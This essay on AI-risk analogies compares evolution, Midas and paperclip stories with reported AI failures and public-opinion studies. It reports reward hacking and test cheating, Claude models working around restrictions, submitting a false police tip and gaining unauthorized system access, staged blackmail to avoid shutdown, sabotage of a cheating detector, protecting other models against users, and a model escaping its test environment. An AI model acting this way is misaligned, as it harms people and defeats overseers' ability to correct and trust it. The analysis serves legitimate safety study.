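A baby inherits its parents' genes but not what they learned. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope assumes that a brain makes at least two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Selection then slightly changes the mix of genes in the population, and the next generation's brains start learning again. Evolution has two levels, a slow one that shapes the learner and a fast one in which the learner picks up its behavior. AI training, by contrast, acts directly on the network that people will use.

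This weakens the comparison between the modern world and deployment. Today's humans learned what to want in a world that already had contraceptives, rather than growing up on the savanna and then moving to a city. Pope therefore regards them as a new training run, and says their behavior is weak evidence about what happens when developers train a system in one setting and use it in another.

Pope also explains humanity's sudden rise differently. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Pope calculates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution even if humans passed on only one part in 10,000 of what they learned. In his view, the leap came from removing this enormous waste, and AI developers have no comparable waste left to remove.

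Pope imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because the "insane space clowns" who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars from this. In another discussion, Pope wrote that drawing inferences about machine learning from evolution was "only slightly less absurd" than studying dairy products to understand cheesy humor.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the mechanisms nearly always differ in some way. A reply to Mowshowitz defended the carmaker example by arguing that two cases can look alike and have completely different causes. Another critic doubted Pope's account of the leap. Many animals already pass on benefits without genes, for example by teaching their young or, in the case of beavers, leaving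 them a dam, so it would be surprising if such a huge gain had gone unused until humans appeared.

Pope's case about goals is good but incomplete. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, discussed below, extends it by arguing that no set of genes could reliably give an adult brain a highly abstract goal in every environment. If so, evolution's failure to do this is little evidence that people who train the "brain" itself would also fail. Pope suggests that a more informative comparison is the way a person learns values from rewards during one lifetime. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because most children pick up many of the values of the people around them, but few grow up to want exactly what their parents and teachers rewarded.

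Pope also points out that developers can act against a bad desire before it causes trouble. A summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* explains that the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so selection could not act against a craving for it. Developers can put the equivalent of ice cream into training and penalize a system that takes it. This works for temptations they can foresee and stage safely. They can't give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see what it does, and a staged chance may not fool a very capable system.

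He doesn't rule out very rapid progress. AI could speed up AI research, or systems could choose their own training data. He considers the second more dangerous because it might lead the systems' values away from human ones. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. People who expect good behavior to carry over tend to imagine closely supervised AIs, while the pessimists imagine more independent ones. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

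### Breeders, tigers and pugs

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared AI developers to animal breeders. He called natural selection a "relatively weak analogy" for training because developers can shape training deliberately. If humans had been bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thinks, they would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, it might plausibly not fail until human abilities were far beyond their current level.

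In the same essay, Christiano says powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and agrees that training a system to maximize a reward does not generally make the reward its goal. So he accepts that inner misalignment can occur, but disputes whether evolution shows that it will occur despite efforts to prevent it.

Critics raised Christiano's objection again after the 2025 book. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that breeders decide which environments their animals experience, just as developers decide what text a model learns from. (Gradient descent is the usual method of training a network.) Another critic complained that Christiano's point threatened a whole chapter of the book and that the chapter's supporting material didn't seem to answer it.

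A member of MIRI's staff, giving a personal answer, used the example of tigers. A tiger's coat is bright orange to a human eye, but many of the animals it hunts can hardly tell orange from green. Selection made the tiger hard for its prey to see but did nothing to stop it from becoming conspicuous to others. Similarly, developers can select only for what they know how to check, and everything else about the system is free to vary. Even ordinary breeding has side effects, such as the breathing trouble of pugs, which people bred for their looks.

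The critic replied that training doesn't pick at random from all the networks that would pass the tests. It tends to find simple solutions, and developers can give a network billions of examples, which no dog breeder could do. On this view, the remaining problem is that developers don't know which examples would produce the values they want. This describes the danger more precisely than saying that a network might do anything the tests don't check. The problem is still serious, because the simplest solution need not be the right one. For the maze agent, "reach something red" may well be simpler to learn than "reach a door".

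### How much can one case show?

A few months after the book came out, *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) attacked the comparison in general while partly agreeing with its conclusion. It accepted only that human evolution shows such a mismatch is possible, and disputed how likely one is in AI.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that training usually produces the wrong goal (90 percent of the time) or rarely does (10 percent). If human evolution were a perfect stand-in for training, the single case of a mismatch between what evolution selected for and what humans want would raise the probability of "usually" from 50 to 90 percent. Now suppose there is only a 20 percent chance that evolution is similar enough to training to be relevant, and that otherwise a mismatch is as likely as not. The chance of seeing a mismatch is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 if "usually" is true and 0.2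 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42 if "rarely" is true, so the same case raises the probability of "usually" only to 58 percent.

How likely the evolution analogy is to apply to AI is a matter of judgment, but the objections give good reasons to put the chance well below 100 percent. Natural selection acted through genes, without foresight or any attempt to prevent the mismatch, whereas developers can test for unintended goals, change the training examples and try again. Defenders of the analogy can fairly reply that developers may still fail, but human evolution doesn't show how often people who try to prevent a mismatch will fail.

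*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that better evidence has made the comparison obsolete. Someone estimating the death toll of a particular war should use reports from that war rather than the average for all wars. Evolution might have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI in 2005, when nothing like today's large language models existed. But researchers can now train a network toward one objective and observe what it does in a new setting.

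The story also supports only part of the larger argument. Humans are capable goal-seekers whose goals differ from the criterion that shaped them, which supports the first premise and half of the second. Contraception involves no seizure of power, so the story doesn't support the third. It supports the fourth only slightly, because birth control spread much faster than selection could respond, but nobody was there to correct humans, whereas AI companies have staff who can correct their systems.

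### Intentions, birth rates and babies

People who tell the story often talk as though evolution were a person. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight summarizes the usual argument by describing evolution as "trying" to make people maximize fitness and "hoping" that pleasure will get them to do it. In his 2007 essays, Yudkowsky jokes about an "Evolution Fairy", although he also explains at length that no designer was involved. Literal-minded readers can use this wording to dismiss the argument by pointing out that evolution doesn't want anything.

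Soares accepts that evolution can't want anything but doesn't find this comforting, because an AI might look at humanity's confused and conflicting wishes and conclude that humans have no clear goals either. But the argument doesn't require evolution to have intentions, only a criterion by which the process selects and a mind whose goals differ from that criterion. Sotala's doubts about the criterion therefore matter more than the objection to saying that evolution "wants" something.

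The same summary by dynomight cites falling birth rates as evidence that evolution "failed", which leads people into a different subject. The discussion under Cannell's essay moved on to the world's fertility rate, which one participant put at 2.3 children per woman, and then to the Amish and whether education makes women have fewer children. Some predicted that groups with many children would eventually replace the rest. That might happen, but it has little to do with AI. If birth rates doubled because people discovered they enjoyed large families, they would still be having children for enjoyment, not to spread their genes.

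In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky is glad that humans have many desires instead of a single drive for fitness, because a species devoted to fitness would fill the galaxies with efficient replicators and have no use for music or chocolate. He imagines people learning what selection favored and asking, "Where's the fun in that?" Words like "failure" and "misaligned" can make the story sound like praise of childbearing and criticism of people who use contraception, which is nearly the opposite of what he meant.

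## How real AI failures compare with the stories, 2016 to 2026

Evolution is only one example of an optimizing process that produced minds. AI developers have since trained many systems and seen some of them fail, so researchers can now compare the stories with real machines.

### The boat that never finished

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known early failure. OpenAI was training agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favor those that earn more reward. One test game was CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

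The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

Suppose the course has 30 targets worth 10 points each, so a boat that hits them all and finishes collects 300 points. If the three lagoon targets come back every 10 seconds, a boat that circles for three minutes can hit each of them 18 times and collect 540. In general, extra rewards along the way can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based" (DeepMind, 2020). In the simplest version, the designers give every position on the course a value, and each move earns the agent the new position's value minus the old one's. A boat that goes from a position worth 40 to one worth 55 earns 15 points but loses them on the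 way back, so a full circle earns nothing.

The boat is a small, real example of the Midas problem, in which a goal is met as stated but not as intended. But the system controlling it had no representation of a race, so the example can't show whether a system that understood racing would have behaved better.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an example of the other kind of failure in 2022. They trained an agent on a platform game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin was a sound objective, but the agent had learned something else that earned the same reward during training. It was a real case of the failure imagined for the maze agent in 2019, and like that agent, it was merely a faulty product.

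### Cheating on software tasks

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Developers now train language models with a lot of human feedback, and the models can recognize when a trick is cheating, but some still cheat.

How often AI models cheat depends heavily on the task. In METR's 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of runs on a set of AI research tasks, including every run of one task, but in fewer than 1 percent of runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the difference arose because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. A single "reward hacking rate" for a model therefore means little without a description of the test.

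Developers also publish system cards, reports on how a new model performed in safety tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, covers destructive actions and evasions of restrictions rather than reward hacking. On one test, Mythos Preview failed 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.5. On another, in which testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, it acted destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses.

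The improvement is real, but a low rate can still produce many incidents. At one evasion per 10,000 responses, a hundred million responses would include 10,000 evasions.

### Is there a goal behind the failures?

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues looked for signs of instrumental convergence in language models. They compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, which they expected to pursue more instrumental goals, with models trained on human ratings. They reported cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself without being asked. These cases show that a model can come up with such a subgoal in a test, but not how often one would act on it in ordinary use.

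In a test the same year, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs.

The experimenters deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure does not measure how common blackmail is elsewhere. The models may also have treated the situation as fiction. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether this was a test, the model blackmailed the executive 55 percent of the time if it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of the time if it concluded that it was a test. This difference makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting and supports the worry that models behave better when they suspect a test.

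Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so in the same way each time. An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left has a bias, while one whose arrows land all over the target has a high variance. For AI models, the paper uses the formula

error = bias² + variance

and defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means that a model always makes the same mistakes, as a competent pursuer of the wrong goal would. A score of 1 means that its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

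The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 models the same questions and programming tasks, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. When asked one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

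Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to keep pursuing it. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

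This is the best evidence so far against imagining every AI failure as a small paperclip maximizer, but "more incoherent" is easy to misread because it describes a share of the error. Suppose a new model replaces an old one:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 33% |
| New model | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 67% |

The new model is twice as incoherent by this measure, yet its answers vary less than the old model's.

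The more important limitation is that nearly all the tasks had correct answers and the scoring rewarded them, so the boat's problem could not arise. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and worry that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias would account for most of the error as models improve, because the other sources of error would shrink. Their results therefore count against a coherent alien goal like the one in Yudkowsky's laboratory story, but not against the Midas problem, which can produce coherent failures, as when o3 cheated in every run of the same task.

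### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes things Claude did on real websites during tests and internal use. Claude submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw, and got around limits on its tools and on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

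According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classed most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, since getting past an obstacle helps with almost any task. But Claude was trying to finish an assigned job. A paperclip maximizer would also have collected resources for later and protected itself from correction, and neither behavior appears among the report's categories.

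One case is closer to the genie stories. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On July 18 it reached a police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

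Yudkowsky's burning-building story predicts that a list of prohibitions will always have a gap like this. Most people given the same list would have understood that inventing a witness was worse than creating an account. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them.

A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

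Anthropic identified two recurring problems in these cases. The first was recklessness, which it defined as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task", a description that would also fit the sorcerer's broom. The second was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that the systems were real. This second problem doesn't fit the usual stories, because their machines have the wrong goal but an accurate picture of the world. A maximizer that mistook the real Earth for a simulation would be dangerous for a different reason, and giving it a better goal might not help.

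Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents and missed one from January 2026. The second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged. This search found no further case of similar severity. Four in 481 million is not a fair failure rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to reach a real system.

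People found the failures, and Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. But it acted after the fact, sometimes months later, and relied on an AI to check the records of other AIs. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had put the risk that independent misbehavior by that summer's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". None of the later incidents came close to a catastrophe, but they make it easier to understand why the report did not call the risk fully negligible.

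### The Riemann hypothesis

A story older than the paperclip maximizer involves a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Writers on AI credit Minsky with suggesting that such a machine might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. A wiki entry, *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him, and refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). In its version, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible, and wipes out humanity along the way. Bostrom used the example again in 2014.

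The story of an AI seeking a mathematical proof has one advantage over the paperclip story, because mathematicians really did want a proof and more computing power could plausibly help find one.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. In his account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a suitable version of the real problem, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

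Proving the Riemann hypothesis evidently did not require the catastrophe in Minsky's example. The example suggests that the problem might be too hard for any ordinary amount of computing, and most people also overestimated its difficulty. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computing the proof took, and Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge did not disclose it. But Anthropic already had the computers, so Claude did not have to seize them.

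This doesn't refute the story, which is about an optimizer with a single unlimited goal and enough power to take whatever it needed. Claude worked with a mathematician who chose the direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta article that describes months of expert guidance and contrasts that guidance with hundreds of results OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. So an AI can sometimes do mathematics without close guidance and without causing a disaster. But this can't settle whether an all-powerful optimizer would take the Earth, because people who believe it would and people who doubt it would both have expected these systems to return a proof and stop.

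The proof counts against the idea that any AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would also be able and inclined to take over the world. Yudkowsky's reaction was more careful. He called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium that was not yet weapons grade. He expects the same methods to work for anything people can test, including improving AI. Williams suggests that this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. They disagree about how capable AI will become, which is the first premise. The proof provides very little evidence about whether AI's goals will be wrong.

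Proofs are also unusually safe to ask for, because passing a computer's check is almost the same as succeeding. The people checking this proof still took precautions that would have caught cheating. They confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement, and they checked a stripped-down copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed his own checks. The proof's 17 million lines don't contradict the finding that models become erratic over long tasks, because Lean rejects invalid steps, and Hägele and colleagues expected errors to accumulate only where nothing corrects them.

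Mathematicians had a mild version of Midas's problem. They had wanted a proof partly because they hoped it would explain something, and they received one that nobody could read. According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used AI to produce a 265-page guide within two days, but it relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Mathematicians can still revise their request and spend the next few years asking for an explanation.

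### Story by story

| Story | What has happened on a small scale | What has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| King Midas and the genie | The boat circled for points, o3 copied answers, and Claude sent a tip that its instructions had not forbidden | A badly stated objective that people could not withdraw |
| The paperclip maximizer | Models got around restrictions, and resorted to blackmail in staged tests to avoid a shutdown | An AI that gathers resources without limit or defeats a serious attempt to stop it |
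| Evolution and contraception | An agent trained to get a coin ran to the end of the level | A widely used model whose abilities leap ahead while its good behavior disappears |
| The corporation | Systems gamed the measure that earned them reward, as Wells Fargo's employees did, and overseers noticed late | An organization that does harm with no human staff who could refuse or report it |

The Midas story has the most real examples, including systems people use every day. Evidence for the paperclip story is weaker. The clearest cases of self-preservation come from invented situations, while in the cases on real websites, the AI systems were persisting at a task they had been assigned.

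Some failures fit none of the four stories. In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which it taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks from Claude's real development. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to weaken the program 12 percent of the time.

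As a remedy, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It went on cheating, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways too, and that permission to cheat broke this association. The genie stories don't include this kind of spread, since a genie that grants a wish too literally doesn't become treacherous as a result.

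Anthropic has described test cases in which a model acted against its user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human coworker. The paperclip maximizer would protect another machine only if that led to more paperclips. A model trained on a great deal of writing about loyalty might protect another model for reasons closer to a person's, or because it is imitating someone who would.

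Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail threats to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. The company says newer models no longer make such threats. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but if it is correct, Claude may have been copying the villains in stories about AI. That would make the blackmail weaker evidence than it first seemed for Bostrom's argument that an AI would resist shutdown for the sake of its goal.

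## What audiences took from the stories, measured 2024 to 2026

No published experiment appears to have compared the stories of King Midas, the paperclip maximizer, contraception and the corporation. The closest evidence comes from studies of plain arguments, essays, a public talk and campaign messages about AI risk.

These studies measured whether people understood the argument, believed it, or acted on it, three outcomes that people often confuse. Someone may be able to explain why a machine would avoid being switched off and still think nobody will ever build such a machine. Someone else may believe AI will wipe out humanity but misunderstand the argument, thinking AI will do it out of hatred. A parent may sign a petition for safety tests because of a child's chatbot, without having thought about extinction.

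### Understanding the argument

The closest thing to an experiment on metaphors for AI is FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a communications guide based on interviews, focus groups and surveys. According to its *Methods Supplement* (2026), the survey experiments included 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. All the metaphors were about bias. In interviews, the researchers compared AI to various things, including an amplifier, a telescope, steroids, a credit score and a rigged game, and they later recommended "echo" and "amplify".

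Reading that AI amplifies society's biases helped people see that AI isn't automatically objective, but only marginally improved their understanding of the next step in the argument, that biased AI can harm people of color. A metaphor that helps people understand one step of an argument may do little to help them understand the next. If so, many people who hear the Midas story would learn that a machine can have the wrong goal, but not why it would resist correction.

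In the interviews and focus groups, some participants said at first that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over human societies. They seemed reassured after reading that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data and has no consciousness. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it wanted people to talk about bias and regulation. These participants had probably been afraid of a machine that comes alive, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require AI to be conscious, so the explanation that reassured them doesn't rebut it.

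Metaphors can also make people feel they understand more than they do. In an experiment with 510 people on environmental terms such as "carbon footprint" and "greenwashing", some metaphors slightly increased readers' sense of having understood the text, but none improved their comprehension. If the paperclip story works the same way, an audience that appears to understand is poor evidence that a talk has succeeded.

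Many people who work on AI don't know the argument's vocabulary either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. In the detailed figures, 21 percent knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16 percent knew a little, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. In the abstract, Field misreports the 21 percent as the share who "had heard of" it.

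Even so, 51 percent of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. At least some of them must have accepted something like the theory's conclusion without knowing the theory. The survey's wording suggests a survival instinct, which Bostrom's argument doesn't need, so an expert could reject the statement and still accept the argument.

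Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. Concern about the risks may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

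Field also asked the experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the idea that AIs will develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is close to Chiang's view.

Campaigners have noticed the problem with jargon. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports on an event in Berkeley for people who make online videos about AI. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told them that terms such as "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to ordinary people. In bars and airports, he opens with "I think we might all die", which reliably gets people to ask for more but contains none of the four premises.

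No researchers in these studies told people one of the stories and then asked whether a machine with no feelings would still have a reason to prevent its owners from switching it off. That would be a direct test of understanding, and it would be easy to write.

### Believing it

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a 2024 poll in which AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how they felt about its list of arguments for existential risk. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one argument, and then estimated the chance again.

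In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time, so the poll is rather weak evidence that the arguments had any effect.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, yet they rated it the third most compelling. Perhaps they rated it highly because the claim was believable, even though it gave them no reason to fear extinction. Asking an audience whether they found a story convincing may be an equally useless way to learn whether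 it made them more worried about AI.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human affairs getting out of control: that people with much more power might choose futures that others would find catastrophic, that AI would help people develop dangerous technologies, and that events would move too fast for anyone to make real choices. Wiener used the story of the enchanted broom to express this last worry. Arguments about new agents came next, including AI Impacts' own version of the four premises.

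This ranking is at most weak evidence that the corporation story, in which the dangerous agent consists of people, persuades readers better than the paperclip maximizer. If AI Impacts divided its 500 participants evenly, only about 45 read each argument. In a group that small, a true share of 20 percent could easily be measured as anything from 8 to 32 percent. Researchers would need about 1,100 readers per story to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a story that raises the estimates of 20 percent of its readers and one that raises those of 25 percent.

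Counterarguments seem to have made a larger difference. In the first small poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In two later rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Outside surveys, people usually hear objections too, such as Tyson's reply that he would just unplug the machine.

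The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. A commenter suggested that it may have reassured many participants, because the experts cited put the chance of extinction at around 5 percent, while participants' own estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11.

Experts were no easier to persuade than the public. Field randomly gave each expert one of four readings: an excerpt from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, which argues that an optimizer may ruin whatever its objective leaves out; an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies; a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; or, as a baseline, a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. The experts found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing, but none of the readings significantly changed their views. Only 87 people reached this part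 of the survey, about 22 per reading, so Field could have missed a modest effect.

This would be a small success for the Midas story, but it's unclear whether the experts read it. Russell's full comment compares the problem to the Midas legend, but Field doesn't reproduce the excerpt and describes it only as a summary of "alignment fears" from a highly esteemed expert. The experts may have been responding to the mathematics, or to Russell's name.

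Storytellers often say that the paperclip maximizer "wants" paperclips, and critics worry that such language misleads people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this worry on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without wording that described AI in human terms. The wording made little difference to their views on AI. This is mildly reassuring, but they read the articles only once, and years of such language might have more effect.

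Another 97 participants instead read warnings about flawed proxies, power-seeking and deception, which also covered Hinton's departure from Google and Anthropic's blackmail test. Afterward, their view of AI's effect on society was 0.40 points more negative on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing had fallen by 0.32 points. Plain explanations of the danger can therefore change some opinions in a single sitting, even if they don't use the paperclip story.

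Hou and colleagues could not tell whether the warnings had increased fear of losing control, perhaps because they asked different questions before and after. The first set included mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included much stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Because the later statements were stronger, agreement fell in every group, but it fell by only 0.14 points among people who had read the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points among the rest. The warnings may well have increased this fear too.

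A story may also have more effect if it follows a single victim. In a 2024 experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk from AI, such as a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon. None of the stories was about an AI with a goal of its own. Some versions followed one victim, and others gave statistics about many. All the stories increased concern, but those with a single victim increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

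By this standard, Hawthorne's version of the Midas legend has an advantage because Midas's daughter turns to gold. The paperclip maximizer story kills everyone but singles out no individual victim, and the contraception example has no victim. But greater concern doesn't show that people's beliefs became more accurate, since a vivid story about a false danger would presumably increase concern too.

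### The Harvard talk

The largest reported changes of mind came from people who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which he and Yudkowsky compare AI training to human evolution. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then discussed it with him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, before the audience asked questions.

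*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who answered a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. This rise makes the effect look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

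Newcomers moved most:

| How much people had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row represents only two people who lowered their estimates, which is too few to tell us much about experts. The other rows fit the simple explanation that an argument has the most effect on people who haven't already made up their minds about it.

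The audience did not represent the general public. People who go to hear a talk with that title are likely to be worried already, and the Harvard audience's figure before the talk was ten times the 5 percent median that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. About 180 people attended, so roughly half are missing from the comparison, and those who stayed to answer the second survey may have liked the talk more. Some may also have given a higher number out of politeness, although the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

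The question's wording pushed estimates upward. People had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which grants a good part of the fourth premise, failed correction. Someone who expected governments to step in could choose 70 percent and still think the real danger was much lower.

The event can't show which part of the evening persuaded people, whether it was a comparison with evolution, the answers to Kestin's objections or the company of other worried people. No comparison group heard a different talk, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

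### A real incident

In the summer of 2026, campaigners gained a real incident they could cite instead of a story. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

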